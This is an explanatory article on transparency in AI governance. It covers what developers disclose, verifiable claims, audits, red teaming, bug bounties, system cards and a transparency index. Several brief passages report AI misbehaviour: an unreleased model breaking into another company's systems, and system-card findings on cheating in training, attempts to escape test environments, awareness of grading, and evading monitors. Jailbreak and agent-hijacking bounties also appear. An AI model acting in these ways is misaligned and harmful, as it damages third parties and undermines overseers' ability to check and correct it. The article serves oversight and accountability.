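# Transparency as a principle of AI governance: what AI developers disclose about their operations and systems, and to whom

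## What does transparency mean when it is asked of an AI developer?

Transparency in AI governance is the principle that AI developers should make information about their operations and systems available to people inside and outside the organisation. This information ranges from the data used to build a model to who in the company can stop its release. For years developers mostly decided for themselves what to publish, but since 2025 California, New York and the European Union have legally required them to disclose some of this information.

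Most of the argument concerns foundation models, which many writers call general-purpose models. A developer trains such a model on a very large amount of text, images or other data, and the same model can then write code, summarise a report or answer customers' questions. Training passes the data through layers of simple connected units and adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, whenever the output is wrong. There are billions or trillions of weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. Some laws use training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, to decide which models need the most care.

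An evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network, or how it tends to behave. Deployment means putting the model to use, which can include selling access to the public or giving the model to the developer's own engineers before outsiders know about it. An AI system is the model together with the software and safeguards around it.

### What developers know and others do not

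A developer knows what data it used, which safety problems turned up and how the model did on internal tests, but the people who must rely on the model or regulate it mostly do not. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, counts this gap among the main obstacles to managing AI risk. Outsiders cannot close the gap by repeating the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Testing the public product reveals only part of what they need to know, since the leading companies have more capable models in-house than the ones they sell.

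An AI model can do harm even if it has not been released. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI then changed several of its safety practices. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes a worse possibility, in which a developer trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it exists.

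The developer also decides which tests to run, and if it never tests for a hazard, it has no findings to disclose. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* draws a comparison with tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical companies, and its list of bad practices starts with influence over what research gets done, before turning to what the firm shares. Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold information. Bengio and colleagues name intellectual property and the security of the model, but add that withholding information can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed data. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI on its 2025 index of developers' disclosures, describes the entire industry as opaque about training data, training compute, how people use the models and how the models affect society.

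### Operations and systems, insiders and outsiders

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines transparency as giving people inside and outside the organisation information about "the characteristics of an AI developer's operations or their AI systems". The report, which has 59 authors, is about how developers could back up their claims.

An AI developer can disclose information about its operations or its systems, to insiders or outsiders. Information about operations covers how the developer makes decisions, what safety procedures it follows, what resources and incentives it has, and how it uses its own models. Information about a system covers its training data, abilities, limits, test results and safeguards. Insiders are the developer's staff, management and board. Outsiders are everyone else, including regulators, customers, auditors, researchers,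 competitors and the general public, who do not all need, and should not all get, the same information.

Outsiders most often hear about a developer's AI systems. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. By 1 September it had run more tests and confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, with the right tools and access, Astra can discover unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step.

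Insiders need information about systems too, because few of a developer's staff run the tests themselves. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's document on how it assesses and limits severe risks, employees may ask for a summary of a model's test results, along with what the internal Safety Advisory Group recommended on the model's risk level and safeguards. OpenAI keeps back some highly sensitive material. (The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the rule may change.)

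Disclosure about operations, by contrast, describes a developer's procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California and European Union law, publicly explains how staff sort and investigate safety incidents and how the company decides that the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. Most of this would apply to any frontier model OpenAI builds.

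People at the top of an organisation may also lack information about its operations. In April 2026 Anthropic amended its safety policy to require regular briefings for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the company's board. The trustees do not work in the laboratories, so without this requirement they would depend on what executives chose to tell them.

Some people fall between insiders and outsiders, because they work for other organisations but see part of what a developer's employees see. In November 2026 OpenAI began bringing in assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that test or study AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) sets out the rules for their work. The assessors are to work on site, in a secure environment, and talk to employees. How much they see is disputed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief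 executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

Information about a developer's operations can't replace information about its systems, or vice versa. A reader can know every test result for a released model and still not know who decided to release it, or who advised against it. A 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, bases its case for regulation on this point. It proposes rules that cover the large developers rather than particular models or uses, arguing that such rules would do most to help policymakers and the public understand the risks. A useful disclosure often needs both kinds of information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) asks for four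 categories of information about models that a company uses in-house. Two of them, capabilities and safety mitigations, are mainly about the system, while the other two, usage and governance, are mainly about the company.

### Accountability

People often use "transparent" and "accountable" interchangeably. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article on the European Union, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens gives accountability a narrower meaning that can be checked. He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

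The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences can be a fine or a criminal penalty, but Bovens also counts bad publicity that ruins a career. The consequences only have to be possible. For Bovens, this possibility distinguishes being held to account from merely handing over information, though he grants that some scholars consider reporting, justifying and debating enough.

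Transparency alone falls short of accountability, because the information a company publishes need not reach a forum, meaning a body with the standing to question the company. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it describes as voluntary, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, with redactions, on what its models can do, what threats they pose and whether the benefits justify the risk. Anyone can read these reports and criticize their reasoning in public, but the policy gives readers no right to an answer. Bovens would accept that a company can impose a duty on itself and that damage to its reputation is a consequence, but the general public still lacks the position of a forum. The Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closer, since it can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and has the power to approve the reviewers.

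Accountability can also exist without publicity. A regulator could summon a developer, read its internal test results under a duty of secrecy and fine it, without the public learning what the results showed. But the developer must still disclose something, at least to the regulator, because accountability in Bovens's account begins with informing the forum, which here is the regulator.

Accountability also has a looser sense. In a later article, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a mechanism, the relationship just described, from accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in an organisation. A company that promises to be accountable without saying to whom is using the word in this looser sense.

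### Openness, explainability and verifiability

Openness means releasing a system's weights, code or data. Brundage and colleagues treat it as something that helps transparency but is sometimes inappropriate for reasons of privacy, safety or competition. A developer can easily provide one without the other. If a company posts a model's weights for anyone to download but does not disclose its training data or safety tests, the model is open and researchers can experiment on it freely. They can learn little from the weights, however, about how the model was trained and tested. OpenAI did the reverse with Astra in August 2026, when it told the public about a dangerous ability in a model that nobody outside the company could download.

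Explainability concerns single outputs, such as a bank's decision to reject a loan application. The applicant may want to know which facts about them counted against it. If the bank uses a simple scoring formula, it can answer completely while keeping the formula, its error rate and the bank's procedures secret, so the applicant gets an explanation with very little transparency. A developer of foundation models, by contrast, could publish its training data, its test results and the minutes of its safety meetings and still be unable to say why the model produced a given sentence. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and that the techniques for looking inside a model rest on large simplifications and can mislead. A duty to disclose cannot produce an explanation that the developer does not have.

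Brundage and colleagues call a claim verifiable when it is precise enough to be false and when evidence and arguments can bear on whether it is true. Their examples of claims a developer might make include a promise to follow its specified data usage protocols and a promise to act in line with society's interests. An investigator with access to the records could test the first promise, but it is hard to see what would count as breaking the second.

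Readers may be unable to check even a precise claim. OpenAI states in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it encrypts unreleased weights and logs access to them, but the public has no way to confirm this. This problem is central to the argument in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that transparency alone cannot support well-judged trust. Many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, and outsiders have reason to doubt a company's assessment of itself. The paper recommends rigorous verification by third parties. An auditor can read the access logs, confirm the claim and publish a single sentence saying so, which verifies the claim while making very little public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a "trust but verify" approach, which uses what developers know about their own technology and lets somebody independent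 check it.

### Where the principle came from

The demand for transparency is older than foundation models. It goes back to the 1970s, when lenders began to score consumers' credit automatically and people wanted to know what went into the score. Nicholas Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska coined the phrase "algorithmic transparency" in 2016, in work on news organisations' algorithms. By then a research community had formed around a workshop called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, which led to a regular conference of the Association for Computing Machinery. The typical worry was a program that sorts people, such as one that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending. European data protection law, in force from May 2018, gave people what many call a right to explanation of automated decisions, though lawyers disagree about what it entitles them to.

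Between 2016 and 2019, companies, researchers and governments also wrote many statements of AI ethics, and transparency appeared regularly in them. Of these, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) carries the most official weight. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted it that May as the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and the G20's leaders welcomed principles drawn from it a month later. One of its five principles is "transparency and explainability", and accountability is a separate principle. Under the OECD's 2024 revision, those who build or run AI should help people understand what systems can and cannot do, make them aware when they are dealing with one and, where feasible, give plain information about what led to an output. They should also give people harmed by an output enough information to challenge it.

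All of this is about systems, so a developer could fully satisfy the transparency principle without disclosing how its managers weigh a safety warning against a launch date. The international standards body ISO (2025) also kept to AI systems when it published a taxonomy of the information that people need for transparency.

Within a year of the OECD's Recommendation, Brundage and colleagues objected that AI principles are not binding, that it is often unclear what they require in practice, and that people outside a company can seldom tell whether it follows its own. To find out, outsiders would need to know something about the company's incentives and the range of its activities, which is why the 2020 definition also covers the developer's operations.

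## What did the 2020 report on verifiable claims propose?

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published ethical principles. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposed ten ways to give outsiders evidence about whether developers keep to such principles, including more secure computer chips and cash rewards for finding faults.

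The report grew out of an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco of 35 people from universities, AI companies and civil society groups. They first discussed trust in AI development as a whole, but the lead authors narrowed the subject to checkable claims during the writing, partly because reviewers' comments convinced them that they lacked the expertise for the rest. Three of the five lead authors worked at OpenAI for at least part of the project, so a developer's staff helped write the list of things outsiders might demand from developers. Another lead author, Haydn Belfield, said in an announcement from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, that almost all developers wanted to act responsibly but did not know what concrete steps to take.

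### Why claims should be checkable

Brundage and colleagues compare AI with air travel. Passengers trust an aircraft because of the technology, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, not because the manufacturer says in its publicity that safety matters. AI principles had nothing similar behind them, and critics accused companies of "ethics washing".

The report gives three reasons for wanting verifiable claims. People whom AI may harm, and those who represent them, deserve to be able to scrutinise what developers say. Being able to check claims also lets users and governments raise their standards for responsible development. Finally, checkable claims reduce the pressure on developers to cut corners. Suppose two companies would both like to spend three more months on testing, but each suspects the other will skip it and launch first. If neither can see what the other is doing, both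 have a reason to skip the tests. Good evidence that the competitor is testing weakens that reason.

States face the same problem in arms control, which is where the slogan "trust but verify" comes from. It is a Russian proverb that Suzanne Massie, an adviser on Russian affairs, taught to Ronald Reagan, and it became associated with arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. No outside authority can force a state to keep such an agreement. States rely mainly on the threat that if one of them builds the weapon, the others will too, and the threat is weak if nobody can detect cheating. According to the report, arms control is more likely to succeed when:

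- there is a clear line between banned and permitted weapons;
- the weapon seems more horrible than it is useful;
- states can check on each other;
- few states need to take part.

Military AI does poorly on several of these counts because the technology is widely available, acceptable uses are hard to separate from unacceptable ones, and compliance is hard to check. The 2025 California report applied the slogan to companies, an easier case because a government can inspect and punish them.

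### Claims, Arguments and Evidence

In the 2020 report, verifying a claim means assessing how likely it is to be true, because evidence cannot conclusively prove or disprove most claims by an AI developer. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that ordinary software meets an exact specification, but in 2020 the methods for doing this with machine learning were at an early stage.

Brundage and colleagues recommend organising that evidence with Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), a method engineers use in aviation, nuclear power and defence. A claim is an assertion about a system or part of one. It may rest on subclaims, and a claim that people accept without justification is an assumption. Evidence can come from the design, the development process, past experience, tests or formal analysis. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. It can be deterministic,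 probabilistic or a matter of judgement, but engineers should write it down because a reader may accept the evidence and still reject the inference.

The claim "we test our models for safety before release" is very hard to disprove because it does not specify which models, which tests, or what happens after a bad result. A developer could instead write: "Before every public release in 2026, we tested the version we released for the ability to break into a company's network, and we released no model that failed." That claim depends on at least four subclaims.

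| Subclaim | Argument | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| We tested every model we released | Each release has an earlier test on record | Release dates and dated test logs | One release with no earlier test |
| We tested the version we released | Identical files have identical digital fingerprints | Fingerprints of the weights at testing and at release | More training after the test |
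| The test detects the ability | A model that could break into a real network would probably pass similar tasks in a simulated one | Test tasks, and attempts by outside experts to get more out of the model | An expert gets a model that the test cleared to break into a comparable network |
| We released no model that failed | Every released model scored below a limit fixed in advance | Scores, the dated limit and minutes of release decisions | A manager raised the limit after seeing the score |

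Good records could largely settle whether the company tested each model and used the right version. It is much harder to establish whether the test detects the ability. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools. More testing makes the subclaim more likely but can't make it certain.

Even if all four subclaims are true, they cover less than the original sentence seemed to. They leave out biological weapons and models that the company uses only in-house. A developer could truthfully publish the new claim in the same year that one of its unreleased models broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

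Apart from the release dates, nearly all of the evidence is also inside the company, and an offer of access helps only if it covers the right records. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 rating of developers' safety documents, gave one developer zero for outside verification of its safeguards. The developer had said it might show unredacted publications to vetted testers or government agencies, but not that anyone would check whether the safeguards were good enough.

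A safety case applies this kind of reasoning to a whole system. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces it to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and says more and more researchers want to use such methods for frontier AI. Engineers start a safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system. This matters for AI because developers keep changing their models and the software around them, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates direct claims that a system is safe from claims that it is safe only under certain constraints, and a reader needs to know which kind the developer is making.

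### Institutions: audits, red teams, bounties and incident sharing

Brundage and colleagues group their ten mechanisms under institutions, software and hardware. The first institutional mechanism is third-party auditing, for claims whose evidence a developer has good reason to keep private. An independent auditor with access to the records could check each of the four subclaims in the table. They recommended a task force to work out how to conduct and fund audits. Brundage and six of his 2020 co-authors returned to the subject in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which considers the two highest of its four levels of assurance not yet feasible.

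Developers often fail to anticipate how their systems will go wrong or how people will misuse them. A red team looks for these weaknesses by deliberately attacking a system. The 2020 report recommended that developers run such exercises and share their methods. It also suggested a professional community of red teamers from different organisations, which would let smaller companies share the cost. If a developer publishes what its red team tried and found, outsiders can judge whether the safeguards withstood a serious attack.

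Red teaming has since become popular, and some of it is open to the public. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan relaunched a contest with $300,000 in prizes for people who can jailbreak (get around the safeguards of) leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) found broad support for large-scale outside red teaming but few attempts to put it into practice.

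People also disagree about what counts as red teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a field with no consensus on how to scope, structure or assess an exercise, and raises the concern that some exercises are mostly for show. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) explains that because teams can choose which threats to look for, a company can point to its red teaming whenever somebody raises a concern, even if the team looked at only a few of the risks. The claim "we red-teamed the model" is therefore about as hard to refute as "we test our models for safety", unless the developer adds who attacked what, with how much access and for how long.

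Brundage and colleagues wanted AI developers to try paying bounties to outsiders who report bias and safety problems in their systems, as software companies already did for security bugs. In 2020 outsiders had little incentive to look for such problems and no formal process for reporting them. With a bounty, an outsider could test a developer's claim on the product itself and earn money by refuting it. Brundage and colleagues left several questions open, such as how to price a fault and how soon to disclose it. They thought a report could be worth paying for even when nobody knows how to fix the problem, because the developer can at least warn users.

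Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes how the company invited outsiders in August 2021 to examine the algorithm it had used to crop users' photos, which its own assessment had found did not treat everyone fairly. Other companies followed, according to *First, There Were Bug Bounties. Now, Here Come the Bias Bounties* in Communications of the ACM. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI, later planned ten bias bounties, with $10,000 in prizes for the first.

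Safety bounties vary widely between companies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared seven developers. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many dangerous requests, while Google did not pay for jailbreaks and DeepSeek had no bounty. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty. It covers attacks in which text planted by an outsider hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, which fall under private programmes. In July OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

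*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted only six rewards from OpenAI's public programme since July 2025 and a recent average payout of $250, the minimum. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional report under its ordinary security bounty, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). The post's most likely explanation for the few, small rewards is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. But the company does not publish which reports it accepts and rejects, so outsiders can't rule out that few people are looking or that it is reluctant to pay. The post also objects to the 50% rule, since an attack that works only once can do serious damage. The biology bounties it describes at OpenAI and Anthropic can help the companies fix their safeguards, but participants must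 sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the public may never learn how well those safeguards did.

The remaining institutional mechanism is sharing information about incidents, in which an AI system behaved unexpectedly and caused harm or could have. Companies mostly publicise successes, because reporting an incident embarrasses the company while the lessons benefit others. Brundage and colleagues suggested that a neutral third party could collect reports in confidence and remove the names. Outsiders would then know what has gone wrong elsewhere and could ask a developer how it prevents the same problem. Some developers now have a legal duty to report certain incidents to the authorities.

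Developers that share methods and information about incidents are cooperating with competitors, which can raise antitrust problems. American courts have rejected safety as a defence for agreements that restrict competition. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* argues that developers can still cooperate lawfully if they set out in advance exactly what they may share.

### Software: audit trails, interpretability and privacy

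An audit trail is a log of the steps in building and running a system, much like an aircraft's flight recorder. Without one, an investigator may be unable to trace how an accident happened or confirm that a company tested the same version it released. Brundage and colleagues asked standards bodies, which often charge for their standards, to write audit trail requirements for safety-critical AI and publish them for free.

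The European Union has put part of this into law, but it does not apply yet. Article 12 of the AI Act requires record-keeping for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists this among the duties that the Commission proposed to delay. The amendment is now in force, and it moves the date for many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

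The technical standards were also unfinished in June 2026. The international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, had reached its final draft, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture*. Its European counterpart, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was still out for comment among national standards bodies. The international standard covers the logging of events in AI systems, while the audit trail proposed in 2020 could start much earlier, when the developer decides what the system is for.

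Interpretability research tries to find out how a model arrives at its outputs, which tests alone can miss. An image classifier might label a photo "wolf" because there is snow in the background, and it would pass every test in which the wolves stand in snow. An auditor who could see that the model relied on the snow would expect it to fail on other snowy pictures. Brundage and colleagues recommended research aimed at this kind of risk assessment. They also warned that a clear but wrong explanation leads people to trust a system without good reason. Researchers can't easily tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because they have no independent account of the model's workings to compare it with.

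*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) sets a modest target for using interpretability as evidence. By 2028, a developer's submission under the EU's AI Act could include a certificate from a 72-hour audit of the model's internals. The certificate would report how accurately a simple classifier can detect a given property from the model's internal activity, and how much the model's behaviour changes when auditors disable a particular part of it. Neither number would establish that the model is safe, but an auditor could measure both, and a developer could not produce them just by describing its intentions.

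The last software mechanism, privacy-preserving machine learning, is a set of techniques for protecting the data and the model. Users usually can't check a company's promise to keep their data private, and in 2020 few developers had the skills to build stronger protection. The report recommended shared tools, with common measures of how well they work.

One of the techniques, differential privacy, adds random noise so that nobody can learn much about any one person. The report illustrates the idea with a survey. Each person flips a coin and answers honestly if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" or "no" depending on the second flip. If a share p of people would honestly answer yes, the expected share of yes answers is p/2 + 1/4, so a result of 40% suggests that the true figure is about 30%. A single answer reveals little, because someone whose honest answer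 is yes says yes three-quarters of the time and someone whose honest answer is no says yes a quarter of the time. A yes therefore raises the odds that the person's honest answer is yes by a factor of at most three. Differential privacy makes limits of this sort precise. A developer can publish the limit, and an expert can check whether the software stays within it.

Federated learning trains a model across many phones or organisations without collecting their raw data in one place, though the finished model may still memorise some of it. Encrypted computation lets a model run while its data, or the model itself, stays encrypted, but it requires much more computation. It might one day let auditors test a sensitive model without seeing it. For now, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests more ordinary protections, such as showing certain material to only a few auditors on site, and newer ones, such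 as AI-written summaries of records too sensitive to share.

### Hardware: secure chips, compute measurement and academic computing

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer that protects a program and its data even if an attacker gets into the rest of the machine. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the program it is running, and someone elsewhere can check the signature. This is called remote attestation. A customer who pays for a particular AI model could use it to confirm that the cloud provider has not substituted a weaker one.

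In 2020 enclaves were available on ordinary processors but not on the specialised chips that developers increasingly used for AI, and Brundage and colleagues wanted industry and universities to develop enclaves for those chips. Using an enclave could have little effect on speed and accuracy. In one experiment with a small image model on an ordinary processor, each pass through the training data took 12.9 minutes inside an enclave, compared with 12.3 outside, and accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 92.4%. Researchers have broken into some enclaves, so the guarantee is strong but not absolute. The 72-hour audit in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* would take place inside an enclave, and the certificate would include the enclave's digital fingerprint.

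Measuring compute would help outsiders check what a company does with its hardware. An auditor who finds that a developer has far more computing power than its reported projects used can ask what the rest was for. In 2020, however, developers had no standard way to count compute. An operation on 8-bit numbers needs much less hardware than one on 64-bit numbers, so two projects with the same number of operations may have used very different resources. It is also unclear how to count the computing that went into an older model when a developer builds on it. Brundage and colleagues recommended that at least one laboratory account for a single project in great detail, to find out whether a standard was feasible, but they did not call for such reporting to be compulsory. Measuring training compute matters more now, because US state laws use 10^26 training operations to define a frontier model.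 Stanford's 2025 index still found the industry opaque about training compute.

The tenth recommendation was for governments to give academic researchers much more computing power. Academics have less financial interest in a company's results than the company does, but they often cannot afford to repeat its work. With more computing power, they could build open alternatives to commercial models, run large automated tests and check how much computing power a result needed. Repeating the most expensive work has since become much harder, because training costs have more than doubled each year on average. Testing a finished model costs far less than training one, but researchers need the developer to give them access.

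### What verification cannot do

Brundage and colleagues expected their mechanisms to bring gradual improvements and did not think every important claim could be verified. Narrow claims are easier to check than broad ones, but the public tends to care more about the broad ones. For example, an auditor can confirm a model's score on a hacking test much more easily than its general safety. A developer could therefore publish dozens of well-supported claims without showing whether its model is safe, which is what most people want to know.

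People may also not bother to check developers' claims. Many who care about privacy still use services that invade it because the services are convenient, and the authors do not think consumers should have to demand evidence. When someone does show that a claim is false, the people it harmed may lack the power to make the company change. The authors therefore also want regulation that requires developers to provide evidence for important claims and limits uses of AI where society cannot yet ensure responsible development.

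Regulation can also require more than anyone can verify. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* argues that this is already happening in several jurisdictions, whose rules depend on verification methods that only partly exist. Developers and regulators fill the gap with behavioural tests, which are informative, but they treat the results as more conclusive than they are. The paper recommends that rules state the limits of the assurance they demand, while researchers find out which claims can be supported by evidence from inside a model.

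## What do developers disclose about their AI systems?

AI developers publish most of what they disclose about a system in a document that accompanies its release. In 2019 researchers imagined this document would be a page or two long. By 2026 it could run to hundreds of pages, mostly about tests and safeguards, with very little on how the developer built the model.

### From datasheets to system cards

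In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* that people who create datasets should document them, much as electronics manufacturers supply a datasheet with each component. Creators would answer questions such as why they collected the data, what it contains, how they got it, whether the people in it consented, and what people should not use it for.

Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others followed in 2019 with *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card describes who built a model, which uses they intended and how well it works, with separate results for different groups of people. An overall figure can hide poor results for a smaller group. If a face-recognition model is right 95% of the time, and nine-tenths of the test photos show light-skinned people, it could be right 98% of the time for them and only 68% of the time for everyone else.

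Both formats suit a model with one use and a dataset that someone could reasonably describe. Foundation models have thousands of uses, and much of their training data comes from the web. Many developers therefore also publish a technical report, which resembles a scientific paper and explains how they built and tested the model.

A system card covers a model together with its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A customer who read only about the underlying model would not know about these restrictions.

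Developers also revise or add to these documents. In June, two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic corrected several mistakes in the model's *System Card* (2026), including a misdescribed result and several figures with the wrong model's name, and listed the corrections in a changelog. In October, OpenAI covered a smaller release, GPT-6.1 Terra, in an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead of a separate card.

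### What a 2026 system card contains

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most major system cards in his newsletter, reviewed the new one in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The card first summarises the model's training. It then covers the risks that Anthropic tracks under its Responsible Scaling Policy, such as help with biological weapons, followed by hacking, safeguards, and the model's behaviour as an agent.

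In a long section on alignment, or whether the model does what its developer intends, Anthropic reports on cheating during training, responses to impossible tasks, attempts to escape from a test environment, and signs that the model knew it was being graded. The section also includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic assesses the model's welfare.

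The biology section shows the level of detail. Anthropic asked teams to work on scenarios with the model's help, and graders scored their reports. In a scenario involving bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

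Readers learn a lot from this, including some things that reflect poorly on the product. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the next biological risk threshold, and Mowshowitz agrees. But he objects that outsiders cannot tell what result would have changed that conclusion. He describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then going by feel. Without a limit fixed in advance, outsiders cannot check the decision even if they can check the scores.

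OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, separates the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a risk rating from those it ran for information only. The ratings are public. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), both models in the release rank as Critical for cybersecurity, but only the larger one ranks as High for AI self-improvement.

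How a developer divides up its pages also shows what it is willing to discuss. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes about one page to data and training (pp. 6–7), about 23 to alignment, and about 27 to monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by watching the model, including by reading its written reasoning. None of the first ten main sections is about training compute, energy use, cost or how many people use the product. A regulator worried about a model that evades its monitors would find much more relevant material than an author who wants to know whether OpenAI trained the model on her novels.

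### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

System cards are hard to compare because each developer chooses its own headings. To deal with this, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on the same 100 questions, called indicators. Each indicator covers one kind of disclosure, and a satisfactory answer earns one point. This is the third edition of the index, by researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT.

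The indicators follow a model from its ingredients to its effects:

- 34 are about what went into the model, such as data, human labour, computing power and money;
- 30 are about the model itself, including its size, abilities, risks and release;
- 36 are about what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model, what the rules are and how the company monitors problems.

A few concern the company more than the system, for example whether it publishes a policy on protecting whistleblowers.

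Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. One indicator is whether the company discloses both the amount and the type of hardware it used for the final training run. In 2024 Meta disclosed both, reporting 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4 in 2025, Meta disclosed the type of chip, the H100, and a total of 7.38 million hours of chip time, but not the number of chips. That total could mean 10,000 chips running for a month or 1,000 running for ten months. Wan and colleagues list this as a partial step backwards.

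Two researchers score every answer independently. In 2025 they disagreed on 138 of 1,300 answers and settled these by discussion. A point does not always mean that the public learned the fact in question. A company can earn one by saying that it lacks the information and naming who has it, as when a cloud provider knows how much energy a training run used. It can usually also earn one if a contract forbids the disclosure and it explains the contract clearly.

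In April 2025 the researchers asked 23 developers to fill in a report covering all 100 indicators. Seven did, but others declined, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers then used only public information to write reports for six companies they thought too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

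An AI agent helped with those six. For the average company, it found relevant information that people had missed on 13 indicators but overlooked information they had found on 8. An expert still had to discard findings that only looked relevant.

All 13 companies then received a draft of their scores and had a week to respond. Many later exchanged emails and held meetings with the team. On average, the companies clarified or corrected their answers on about 19 indicators and gained almost 10 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

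Reports that companies wrote themselves scored about twice as high as those the researchers wrote, partly because a company can use its report to publish new information that an outside researcher could not have found. But the companies that did not participate may also be more secretive. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six things anyone can see, such as whether a company publishes its terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of 6, and the rest averaged 3.5.

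### Scores, and the subjects developers avoid

| Edition | Indicators | Companies | Who wrote the reports | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Original 100 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | Same 100 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | Revised 100 | 13 | Seven companies, and the researchers for six | 40.69 | 95 |

The first jump partly reflects the change in method. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same indicators as the first edition, but companies could now include previously unpublished information in their reports. They did so on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This benefited the public, but the companies disclosed the information because they were asked to.

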